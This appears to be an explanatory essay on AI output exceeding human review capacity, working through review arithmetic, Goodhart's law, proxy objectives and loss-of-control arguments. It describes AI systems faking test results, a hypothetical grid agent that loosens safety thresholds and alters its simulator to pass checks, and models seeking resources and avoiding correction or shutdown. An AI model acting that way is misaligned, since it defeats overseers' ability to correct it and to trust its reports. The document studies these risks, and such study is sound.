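# When optimisation produces more than people can check, and whether this leads to loss of control

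## What it means for output to outpace oversight

Automated systems can produce software, prices, trades, designs and research results faster than the people responsible can read and test them. The problem is older than AI, but AI has made it common. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. People at those companies remain responsible for the code, but it is unclear how much of it they understand. The consequences are disputed. Unread output may be dangerous in itself, or it may be fairly harmless as long as the systems pursue the right ends or nothing acts on the output before somebody has looked at it.

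### The terms

An *optimisation process* searches among possible outputs for those that score highest on some measure. For example, the owner of an online outdoor clothing shop might run a program that rewrites the product listings, tries many wordings on visitors, and keeps the ones that attract the most clicks. Trading programs and the training of AI models are also optimisation processes.

Clicks are the program's *proxy objective*, the measure it optimises in place of what the owner wants, which is customers who buy a jacket and keep it. The two usually go together, and clicks are much easier to count. Suppose the program finds that the word "waterproof" attracts clicks to a jacket that only resists a light shower. Clicks rise, and a few weeks later so do returns. Although nothing has malfunctioned, this is *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on the stated measure while failing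 its purpose. (In trained AI systems, researchers also call it reward hacking.) The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, calls the underlying mistake "goal misspecification", meaning an objective that is an imperfect proxy for the developer's intended goal.

*Oversight* is the owner's protection against this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks call for action. An overseer therefore needs enough understanding to notice a problem and enough control to act on it. Review, in which the shop's employees read new listings and can reject them, is only one form of oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) places the overseer outside the ordinary chain of decisions, as someone who can step in without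 taking part in every one. An owner who watches the return rate and can switch the program off would fit that description, but an employee who approves every listing without scrutiny would not. A shortage of review therefore does not necessarily mean a shortage of oversight.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions of *loss of control* and found no consensus, partly because some require the loss to be irreversible and others do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it more broadly as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a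 model. In this broader sense, which is more useful for thinking about overloaded reviewers, loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, whether temporarily or permanently. It can happen through *runaway optimisation*, which is optimisation that continues or strengthens after people would have stopped it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose control over outcomes even if no machine has escaped human direction. In the shop example, the owner can unplug the program at any moment, and so has lost no control by the code's wording. But if nobody in the shop knows any longer what the listings promise, the owner may be unable to run the honest shop they set out to run, and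 by the paper's definition has already lost some control. The paper concludes that people can lose control in this sense to systems far below superintelligence.

### Too much, too fast, too difficult

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that reviewers can do their job only if they have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and both the authority and the practical means to change what happens. The paper says direct review is undermined by the volume, speed and complexity of decisions, which are different problems with different remedies.

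The simplest way for output to outpace oversight is through volume. If a program writes 400 listings a day, an employee could check any one of them in a few minutes but couldn't check them all. Adding employees or slowing the program would solve the problem.

Even a single output can outpace oversight if it causes harm faster than people can notice, decide and act. Suppose the program also sets prices, and a slipped decimal point puts a £200 jacket on sale for £20. Anyone who looked would spot the error, but if orders arrive at 20 a minute and nobody notices for 15 minutes, the shop will have sold 300 jackets at the wrong price. Hiring reviewers wouldn't help unless price changes had to wait for their approval.

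Some output is too difficult for reviewers to check, however much time they have. Suppose the program produces only one listing a week, and it claims, based on laboratory data, that a new waterproofing treatment is safe on infants' skin. The employees could reread the listing many times and still not know whether the claim is true. The shop needs a chemist, or some way for people who don't know chemistry to test the claim.

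In practice the three overlap, since a difficult item also takes longer to read and so uses up capacity. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces things beyond human comprehension, the worry that gave rise to research on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI work that is too abundant or too difficult for unaided people to judge). Their argument concerns the code and experiments of AI developers. In fields where output is scarce but hard to follow, difficulty could well become a problem before volume does.

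### The arithmetic of review

Volume is the easiest kind of excess to quantify. Let *a* be the amount of output that arrives each day and *r* the *review capacity*, the amount that the receivers can properly check in a day. If *a* is no greater than *r*, they can check everything. If *a* is greater, the *oversight gap* is *a* − *r*, and if unchecked items are kept for later review, the backlog grows by that amount every day. *Coverage*, the share of output that somebody properly checks, is at most *r*/*a*.

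*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) makes the same comparison for software teams and explains why the two rates diverge. A program's owner can run more copies of it in parallel, so the output rate *a* has no natural limit, whereas the review rate *r* grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity does not expand just because a fleet of AI agents can produce more patches.

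Suppose the shop's employees can review 100 changes a day, 2% of the program's changes are faulty, and a proper review catches 70% of faults. If the program makes 80 changes a day, the employees review them all. These contain 1.6 faults on average, of which the employees catch 1.12 and miss about 0.5, which reach the customers.

Then the owner installs a faster program that writes 400 changes a day, with the same share of faults. The employees read 100 of these, which contain 2 faults on average, and miss an average of 0.6 faults. The other 300 go live unread with another 6 faults, so 6.6 faults escape each day. Output has risen fivefold, while the number of escaped faults has risen nearly fourteenfold.

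In general, if *f* is the share of changes that are faulty and *d* the share of faults that a review catches, then

escaped faults per day = *f* × (*a* − *d* × min(*a*, *r*)).

Below the review capacity *r*, each additional change adds 0.006 escaped faults. Above it, each adds 0.02, a little over three times as many, though the total does not jump at *r*. However far output exceeds capacity, no more than 2% of the changes that go live are faulty, because that is the rate at which the program writes faulty changes. In this simple model, then, the only harm from exceeding review capacity is losing the benefit of review. The model makes the large assumption that *f* stays constant as the program gets faster or optimises harder.

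The formula also shows that reviewers can miss most faults even when coverage is high. If the listings were so technical that a review caught only 10% of faults, 1.44 of the 1.6 faults a day would get through even if reviewers read all 80 changes.

When 400 changes arrive each day, the employees can let the queue grow, skim every change, or review what they can and accept the rest unread.

| Response at 400 changes a day | Changes going live per day | Faults escaping per day |
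|---|---|---|
| Let the queue grow | 100 | 0.6 |
| Skim all 400 | 400 | from 2.4 (skimming works as well as proper review) to 8 (it catches nothing) |
| Review 100, accept 300 unread | 400 | 6.6 |

The queue keeps customers safest, but it causes long delays. After ten working days 3,000 changes are waiting, and a listing written that day will go live six working weeks later. The shop has paid for a faster program but gets only 100 changes a day from it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes limiting what enters review so that inflow stays within capacity, which would give the shop the same 100 changes a day without the wait. Somebody would then have to choose which 100 to review. An AI system would make errors in choosing, and employees would spend the hours that the limit was meant to save.

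Skimming every change gives each one a quarter of the usual review time. This catches more faults than reading 100 changes properly and approving the rest unread only if a skim catches more than 17.5% of faults, which is a quarter of 70%. Skimming is therefore the better choice if most faults are easy to spot, but not if they take patience to find. Romanchuk and Bondar would expect skimming to go badly. They argue that once output passes some multiple of capacity, review stops working as a check, and reviewers approve changes on the strength of stand-ins such as passed automated tests. If so, the share of faults caught would drop sharply at that point, whereas under the formula it declines only gradually. Their argument is structural, and they give no data and no estimate of where the drop would occur.

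Accepting changes unread is the easiest course and probably the hardest to notice from outside, because no queue forms and listings go up on time.

None of these numbers measures danger. Six faults in a car's brake software are far more dangerous than six misdescribed scarves. Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "capability–control gap" for the difference between what AI systems can bring about and what people can govern. They point out that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety, while a constant one may already be unsafe. They also admit that their two quantities have no agreed scale. The shop's rates share a unit, changes per day, but they don't show how harmful a fault is or whether anyone can undo it.

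### Wiener's warning

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a similar problem and also asked what the machine is for. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The article, published in *Science*, grew out of a December 1959 lecture.

Wiener begins by disputing the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it, and that people can therefore interfere whenever they like. His counterexample is a checkers program that could clearly outplay its programmer after ten to twenty hours of working and training, because it adjusted for itself how much weight to give the features of a position.

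Wiener granted that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build, but argued that they may do so only after it has finished its task, so that human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". A working off switch is not enough either, because human action depends on feedback. A person who lacks the information to act is as helpless as one who lacks the means. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand because they receive no signals about where their limbs are.

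In the article's best example, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsellable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The number of bottles is a proxy for profit, but once the market is full, making more bottles no longer increases profit. This can happen even in a slow factory if the owner learns about sales too late to stop production. In a more serious example, a machine learns to fight from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

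From these cases Wiener drew a conditional conclusion. If people use a machine that acts too fast and irrevocably for them to intervene, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". On a strict reading, disaster requires both a bad purpose and a failure to intervene in time. The factory wastes only a few days' bottles on a bad purpose if its owner acts promptly, and if the purpose is good, it makes bottles that sell even when the owner is absent. But Wiener also called the mismatch of time scales between people and machines one of the chief causes of the danger, which gives speed a larger role. Writers who blame the gap between output and oversight can therefore find support in his work, as can those who blame the objective.

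Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. This is a good answer to anyone who fears that machines will develop desires, but it doesn't address the bottle factory, which also has no will and ruins its owner by following instructions. Samuel (1981) later judged, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, that Wiener's fears had turned out "largely unjustified". That seems fair for the computers of the time, but it is less relevant to Wiener's conditional, which concerns machines that people cannot interrupt in time.

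### Four views

Writers today disagree about where the danger lies, and there are four main views. Some think the gap between output and oversight is itself the danger, because people who approve work they can no longer read have lost control of it, whatever the machine is optimising. Others think the danger comes from wrong objectives, and value oversight because it lets people find and correct them. A third group thinks slow human uptake limits the harm, since most output changes little until somebody has read it, tested it and put it to use. Finally, some researchers expect checking to grow along with production, because the machines that produce the work can also help people judge it.

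## The view that the gap itself is the danger

An AI system can have the right objective and still make mistakes. It may misread a request, or the request may leave out something it needed to know. Bodkin and colleagues list such accidents alongside more alarming behaviour, such as faking test results, and point out that human researchers have always run the same risk. On the first of the four views, these ordinary mistakes become dangerous when nobody reads the work any more.

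On this view, AI produces work quickly, but checking it still takes a person's time. When more work arrives than people can check, they keep approving it because that is their job, but they look at each item less closely. The mistakes they miss build up, and when one eventually does damage, the blame falls on people who approved work they had not checked.

### Errors that nobody counts

An institution can easily fail to notice this. *Flow-by-Flow* explains why with a formula. If *V* items arrive, a share *p* contain an error, and reviewers detect a share *d* of the errors, the institution learns of *Vpd* errors and misses *Vp*(1 − *d*). In the online clothing shop, at 80 changes a day, the employees caught 1.12 faults and missed about 0.5. At 400 changes, of which they review 100, they catch 1.4 and miss 6.6. An owner who judges the program by the faults that employees report would see a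 rise of a quarter, while the number reaching customers has risen nearly fourteenfold. The owner would learn of the problem within weeks from returned jackets, but a business where mistakes take years to surface would have no such warning.

Some evidence from patent offices suggests that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time. In research that *Flow-by-Flow* cites, when a promotion left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

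Review can also become a formality when reviewers aren't overloaded. Chin and colleagues describe how Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler called a "tank" on 18 May 2026, the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that a generative AI tool had allegedly produced. The chief executive lost their job. Seven people took part in the four-stage approval process, and some reportedly signed without opening the attachments, so adding reviewers might only have added signatures. The example is imperfect because somebody reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval, and nothing suggests that the seven were short of time.

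Some evidence from AI companies supports the claim by Bodkin and colleagues that volume will overwhelm reviewers before difficulty does. Some engineers at these companies have stopped reading code that they could probably follow if they took the time. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A pseudonymous colleague of his thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These are two people's impressions, but the paper also finds fewer review comments per line of code in open-source AI projects.

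A flaw missed at this stage can get into a trained model, and the developer may have to retrain the model to remove it or may never detect it at all. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that approval without comprehension is meaningless, and propose audits of what the responsible people understand. "Meaningless" is a little strong, because a signature at least establishes who will answer for the work, and someone who expects to answer for it has a reason to look. But the paper also cites the 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and it is hard to see how approving work unread could satisfy that.

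### A falling cost and a stubborn one

The most ambitious version of this view comes from three business-school researchers. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model a whole economy in which every task has two costs. In the simpler version of the model, the cost of automating task *i* is

*c*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) = *i* / *K*,

where *i* ranks tasks from 0 (easiest to automate) to 1 (hardest) and *K* combines computing power with the knowledge available to AI systems. The cost of verifying the result is

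*c*<sub>H</sub>(*i*) = *w* × *t*(*i*) / *S*,

where *w* is the wage, *S* is the stock of human experience, and *t*(*i*) is the time it takes for the truth about an outcome to come out. For a compiler error that is milliseconds, and for a venture capital investment it is years. Reading an investment proposal may take only an afternoon, but the model charges for the whole period during which the verifier is responsible for a mistake that nobody has discovered yet.

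Firms automate a task when doing so costs less than the wage. They can afford to verify it when verification costs less than some budget *B*. This gives four kinds of task:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

As computing power grows, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Computing power alone doesn't move them from right to left, because that takes experience. People gain experience only through practice, and automation may take away the junior work where they get it. So the runaway risk zone grows.

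Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can affordably verify. If the shares are 70% and 50%, the gap is 20 points. They acknowledge that this figure can mislead, because people may be able to verify some tasks that agents can't do cheaply. The runaway risk zone consists of the tasks that agents can do cheaply but people can't affordably verify. If only 35% of tasks fall in both groups, this zone is 35% of all tasks, well above the 20-point gap.

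According to the paper, this zone fills with work that passes its tests and meets its targets but fails the purpose behind them. Its examples include an AI tutor that pleases students by giving them the answers and a trading agent that earns steady returns by taking on a small, hidden risk of ruin. Such work looks sound until its failures show. Firms deploy it anyway, because they save the cost of checking now and bear only part of the loss later. In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray quotes Catalini comparing the result to technical debt that will "at some point" come due.

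The paper calls this hidden cost a "Trojan Horse" externality and gives it a formula:

*X* = (1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s*) × *L*.

Here *L* is the amount of work that agents do, *s* is the share that people verify, and *τ* is alignment, or how closely the agents follow human intent on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 hours of agent work a day, 60% of it verified and alignment at 0.9, the harm is 40 hours a day. If alignment were perfect, the harm would be zero even if nobody verified anything. This makes it hard to use the model to show that the gap is dangerous in itself.

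Catalini and colleagues make the connection with a second equation, in which alignment decays as the gap widens. For a constant gap Δ it settles at

*τ*\* = *T* / (*T* + *η*Δ),

where *T* is the share of human time that goes into steering and verifying, and *η* is how readily the agents drift. With *η* set to 1 and a gap of 0.4, alignment settles at 0.2 if *T* is 0.1, and at about 0.56 if *T* is 0.5. The gap therefore does its damage by letting objectives go wrong. This is plausible for a system that keeps learning from a flawed measure while nobody corrects it. It is less obvious for a program that stays as it was on the day somebody tested it, unless the world changes around it. Either way, the drift is an assumption of the model.

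The model also counts only verified agent work as productive, so the shop's 300 unread listings would contribute nothing, although 294 of them are fine. This makes overload look more wasteful than it is.

The paper's historical examples also don't clearly support this view over its rivals. One is the Texas power failure of 2021, when an energy market designed around short-term price efficiency failed to put a price on resilience. The problem there seems to have been a wrong objective, and it isn't clear that more reviewers would have helped. Catalini and colleagues don't think the bad outcome is inevitable, and they recommend tools that make agents' behaviour easier to inspect, simulated practice for future experts, and systems that become more cautious when supervision weakens.

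### When anyone can submit

A firm can run fewer agents, but a patent office cannot control how many applications inventors file. *Flow-by-Flow* reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. It also cites a study of more than two million preprints, in which authors who started using large language models increased their output by between 24% and 89%.

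The paper defines the load on reviewers as the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes to review. More accurate AI may not reduce this load much, because a reviewer still has to work out whether a passage is a factual claim, an inference or an opinion, and someone may still have to act on each accepted submission.

If load grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a constant amount, load must eventually overtake capacity. Adding extra capacity delays this only briefly. At 30% annual growth, load doubles every 2.6 years, so if an office's capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling its staff delays the overflow by just 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in load delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth works much better, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

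The result depends heavily on the assumption that capacity grows by a constant amount. If capacity also grew by a percentage each year, load would overtake it only if load grew by a larger percentage. *Flow-by-Flow* assumes that AI assistance will speed reviewers up by some limited factor. Anyone who expects the assistance to keep improving as fast as the AI that writes the submissions will reject that premise and therefore the conclusion.

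The argument also deliberately excludes work that a mechanical test can verify, and institutions that control their own caseload, such as a hospital where a fixed medical staff uses AI for diagnosis. An AI company likewise controls its caseload, because it decides how many coding agents to run. Explaining why it wouldn't just run fewer requires the competitive pressure that Catalini and colleagues describe.

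### Ashby's law

Some writers draw on cybernetics for a more general reason why overwhelmed people must lose control. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the field's founders, held that "only variety can destroy variety" (quoted by the Cybernetics Society). By *variety* he meant the number of different states something can be in. Suppose a controller faces 12 possible disturbances and has three possible responses, and no response gives the same result against two different disturbances. The controller then cannot reduce the number of possible results below four (12 divided by 3). To get the same result every time, it needs 12 responses. This is the *law of requisite variety*. Ashby's *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958) relates the law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much error a correction channel can remove from a message.

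Chin and colleagues make requisite variety one of their four conditions for being in control, and extend it to strength and speed. A heater needs enough power for a blizzard, and a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is useless. The number of demands matters too. An air defence system that can shoot down any one missile may fail against 1,000 at once, and a company that can easily answer one freedom of information request may be unable to answer 1,000 on time. AI increases what institutions have to cope with, for instance by making fake evidence easy to produce and hard for courts to expose. Chin and colleagues suggest that, in the extreme case, AI could bring more variety into the world than any human system can handle, and people would lose control of the systems they depend on without any AI having to seize it.

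This conclusion is stronger than Ashby's law supports. The law assumes that no single response works equally well against different disturbances, but in review, rejection does. An employee who rejects every unread listing stops misleading claims, wrong sizes and false prices without having to identify them, but also loses the good listings. Keeping only the good ones requires information about each listing. The law therefore limits how much people can safely gain from output they can't read, but it doesn't show that the output will harm them if they can keep it out.

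Controllers can also use cruder methods. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* objects that buffering reduces variety without matching it, and that a bacterium copes with a complex environment using only two actions, moving about more or moving about less. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month, a rule it can apply without judging any paper's content. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes rationing review by things a clerk could count, such as a patent application's claims and pages, and making submissions beyond the cap wait. In its simulations, which rest on assumed numbers, this delays overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone.

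Chin and colleagues give counterexamples of their own. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without directing each sheep, and a delivery company gets its parcels delivered without steering the trucks. A driver who may not leave the planned route can't get round a closed road, but such restrictions make control possible for someone who could never respond to every disturbance individually. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls applications of the law to human institutions "more art than science". That seems right here, since there is no agreed way to count the variety in a year's code or in the people reviewing it.

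### Aircraft and medicines

People have always relied on work they did not check. Airline passengers don't inspect the aircraft, and few patients could explain how their tablets work. If relying on unchecked work were dangerous in itself, flying and taking medicine would have been mistakes long before AI.

But other people did check, and they had the training to do it and the power to ground an aircraft or keep a drug off the market. Regulators' careful investigation of a medicine also covers the millions of tablets made to the same formula. The shop's 400 changes are all different, so each needs its own check.

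Sampling can make up for some of this. If employees check 100 listings at random and find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all listings are faulty, which may be acceptable for a shop selling scarves. To be equally confident that fewer than one in 10,000 is faulty, they would need to check about 30,000 listings and find no faults. That would take 300 working days at the shop's rate, even if they never overlooked a fault. Sampling is therefore much better at controlling common, minor errors than at ruling out rare, disastrous ones.

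It also helps that people can often check a result without understanding how anyone arrived at it. Catalini and colleagues give protein structures and mathematical proofs as examples, and contrast them with thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could establish its long-term effects. Many pregnant women took the drug around 1960, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The United States largely avoided this because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better safety data, and the manufacturer could not sell the drug without the agency's approval. Catalini and colleagues also expect firms to pay for expert checking where liability makes failure costly to them, as in healthcare, and to skip it where the harm is spread thinly over many people and enforcement is weak.

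Bodkin and colleagues note that the law already requires certified knowledge from nuclear operators and drug manufacturers, but doubt that this precedent applies to AI. Those laws cover engineered systems whose principles are well understood, whereas nobody can yet read an AI model's program and parameters and predict how it will behave. This is a good reason for caution about the models, but it applies less to the code they write, which engineers can read and test like any other software if they have the time.

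The objection is right that not every user has to check everything. But it offers little reassurance about an AI company whose engineers have stopped reading their code, because those engineers are in the position of the aircraft's manufacturer, and users, like the passengers, assume they have checked.

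## The view that wrong objectives are the danger and oversight the correction

If the clothing shop's program writes a good listing, the listing does no harm even if nobody has checked it. Catalini and colleagues model a whole economy in the same way: unverified work has no hidden cost if the agents follow human intent perfectly. Some writers therefore think the danger lies in what machines optimise, and much less in how much of their output goes unchecked.

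Ordinary mistakes vary, so one listing gives the wrong size and another the wrong colour. A program that optimises clicks makes errors that all tend to raise clicks, and it makes more of them as it gets better at optimising. In the shop's arithmetic, the share of faulty changes was assumed to stay at 2% however hard the program optimises, but it should rise if the measure is wrong.

On this view, oversight is still necessary because hardly anyone gets an objective right at the first attempt. The shop's owner discovers that clicks are a poor measure by reading some listings and asking why so many jackets come back. If nobody reads the listings, the program goes on optimising clicks for longer. But the employees don't have to read every listing, because a wrong objective affects many at once and a random sample of 100 will probably reveal it.

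### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a reliable pattern in the data tends to break down once policymakers try to use it to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave *Goodhart's law* its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the result as over-optimisation, in which pursuing a metric can improve a system up to a point, after which pushing it further is useless or harmful.

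El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, explain this with the equation *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *M* is the measure, *G* the true goal and *ξ* the error between them. In the shop, *M* is a listing's clicks and *G* is its real value to the business. Among ordinary listings, most of the variation in clicks may come from differences in real value. But a program that keeps only the listings with the most clicks also favours listings where *ξ* is large, such as the one that wrongly describes a jacket as waterproof.

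How much this matters depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme ones are unusual but not vanishingly rare, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest taking no less than the top 14% of candidates. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors follow a bell curve instead, then by their formula a measure with a correlation of 0.99 can be used to select roughly the best one in 50 billion before it stops being informative.

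### What the measure leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved what happens when an objective omits something. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but the machine's proxy objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so getting more of one eventually means having less of another, and each has a minimum level. The machine keeps increasing its proxy score until it reaches the highest score the resources allow.

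Suppose the shop's owner has £10,000 and lets a program spend it on advertising. The owner cares about two attributes, the custom that advertising brings in and the money left in the bank. If the program spends *x* thousand pounds, the custom is worth 4√*x* thousand pounds, which the shop receives only at the end of the season. Until then the bank balance is 10 − *x* thousand pounds. The program's proxy is the number of visitors, which rises with every pound it spends.

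| Advertising | Value of the custom | Bank balance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £4,000 | £9,000 | £13,000 |
| £4,000 | £8,000 | £6,000 | £14,000 |
| £9,000 | £12,000 | £1,000 | £13,000 |
| £16,000 | £16,000 | −£6,000 | £10,000 |
| £25,000 | £20,000 | −£15,000 | £5,000 |
| £36,000 | £24,000 | −£26,000 | −£2,000 |

The program is useful at first, and the owner is best off when it has spent £4,000. But it keeps spending until its credit runs out, because each extra pound still brings in more visitors. With an overdraft limit of £15,000, the owner ends up with £5,000, and with a limit of £26,000, the owner is £2,000 in debt even after all the takings have come in.

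As long as some money or credit is left, the program can turn it into visitors and score higher, so optimisation cannot settle until the bank balance reaches its floor. The same reasoning proves Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem. For their second theorem, they assume that pushing the world too far in any direction eventually makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, optimisation will reach any given level of harm if the floor of an unnamed attribute is low enough. This is true whatever algorithm the machine uses.

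Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but put only the first two in the proxy because they are easier to measure. The site improves for a while and then becomes worse than it was at the start. The researchers tried every other pair of attributes as the proxy, and each also ended in a loss.

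The theorem assumes that the objective leaves an attribute out completely. If the advertising program counted the bank balance at half its true value, it would stop after spending £16,000, leaving the owner with a total of £10,000. That is a poor result, but more credit would not make it worse. The theorem also assumes that the attributes only compete with one another. In a real shop, some of them support each other. A shop needs money to stay open and receive visitors, so a program that planned far enough ahead would keep some in the bank.

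### Corrections that come too late

The owner could also look at the accounts and stop the advertising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this to their model by letting the person replace the proxy, or switch the machine off, at regular intervals. Each new proxy names the attributes that currently matter most to the person. When the program has spent £1,000, another pound of advertising brings in about £2 of custom, so attracting visitors is a sensible goal. At £4,000, another pound brings in only £1, so it is time to stop.

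They prove that the person gains from each update as long as the machine wastes no resources and does not move too far before the next update. The distance it moves is its speed multiplied by the time between updates. Suppose the program has already spent £1,000, spends another £1,000 a week, and is checked by its owner every two weeks. At the second check it has spent £5,000 and the owner's total is about £13,900, almost the best possible. A program that spends ten times as fast will have spent £21,000 by the first check if it has enough credit, and the total will be about £7,300. The result would be the same if the owner checked the slower program only every 20 weeks.

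On this view, the danger depends on how much changes between one correction and the next, so unread output matters to the extent that it delays correction. If a program becomes ten times as fast, its owner has to check it ten times as often or limit what it can do between checks.

The guarantee also depends on conditions that overloaded people may not meet. In the model, the person sees everything that has happened since the last update, knows what matters most now, and can always switch the machine off. An owner who changes the proxy every morning based on reports nobody has read does not meet those conditions.

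Another remedy is to stop the machine from changing anything its proxy doesn't mention. In the example, the owner could forbid it to spend more than a fixed budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, combining such restrictions with regular updates leads to the best possible outcome. In practice the owner has to know what to protect, since a spending limit protects the bank balance but not the shop's reputation.

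### From a flawed objective to loss of control

The owner who finds an £11,000 overdraft has lost money but can still cancel the advertising. Maier, Maier and David (2025) try to show in *Take Goodhart Seriously* how a flawed objective could lead to loss of control in general-purpose AI systems.

Maier and colleagues begin with two reasons why a trained model never does exactly what its developer intended. The first is estimation error, because developers can train a model on only a limited sample of the situations it will meet. A model trained to recognise insects from photographs may learn to look for leaves, because the insects in the photographs were usually sitting on them. The second is misspecification, because nobody can write down everything people want as a mathematical function. They argue that strong optimisation widens the gap between what the model does and what the developer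 intended, until further training makes the model worse by the developer's own standards. Gaining resources and avoiding correction would also be useful to a model that can plan, and once it is better at resisting people than people are at containing it, people have lost control. Because nobody can tell in advance when either point will be reached, they want a principled limit on how far developers optimise.

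The opening steps are hard to dispute, but they don't establish much. A model that mislabels one photograph in a million fails to satisfy its objective perfectly. Maier and colleagues also count imperfect optimisation among the errors, but some of it is protective, and they themselves recommend stopping training early.

The step about strong optimisation is less secure. Maier and colleagues call the harmful form of Goodhart's law a "plausible default" because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the objective leaves out. But *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) also describes a benign form. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the measure becomes less and less informative at the top, yet the goal keeps rising. The paper also constructs a case in which the goal falls to its minimum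 because the largest errors go with the worst outcomes. In that case, heavy-tailed errors do damage faster when their tails are somewhat thinner, so the thickness of the tails doesn't by itself determine whether strong optimisation is harmful. Maier and colleagues are right that nobody can measure these quantities for a general-purpose AI system, which is a good reason for caution but doesn't make the harmful case the default.

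Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue for a similar conclusion in a different way. They consider a very capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not how the agent reaches them. Suppose such an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The developer could forbid both tricks after noticing them, but could not list every trick beforehand.

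In the simplest version of their proof, the amount of information a developer must supply to make the objective safe is at least

*D* / *p*,

where *D* grows as safe outcomes become rarer and *p* is the probability that the agent can bring about any particular outcome. Everything depends on the numbers. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, *p* is one in a million, and the developer wants a safe result half the time, the minimum is about four million bits. That is half a megabyte, less than many photographs, although the true requirement could be higher. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind, with terabytes to describe one outcome and millions or billions of outcomes to describe. Nobody could supply that much.

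Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with a suitable objective can produce a better outcome than having no AI if the developer restrains the agent enough, for example by keeping it close to an earlier version. This supports the limit that Maier and colleagues propose. But the proof of catastrophe assumes that the objective never changes. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether people could avoid catastrophe by continually updating it, and they acknowledge that deployed models with frozen parameters are not explicitly optimising an objective.

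### Why a system might avoid correction

Maier and colleagues need one more premise, which philosophers call *instrumental convergence*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some things would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples, as listed in *The Veto Variable* (2026), are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A robot that fetches coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off.

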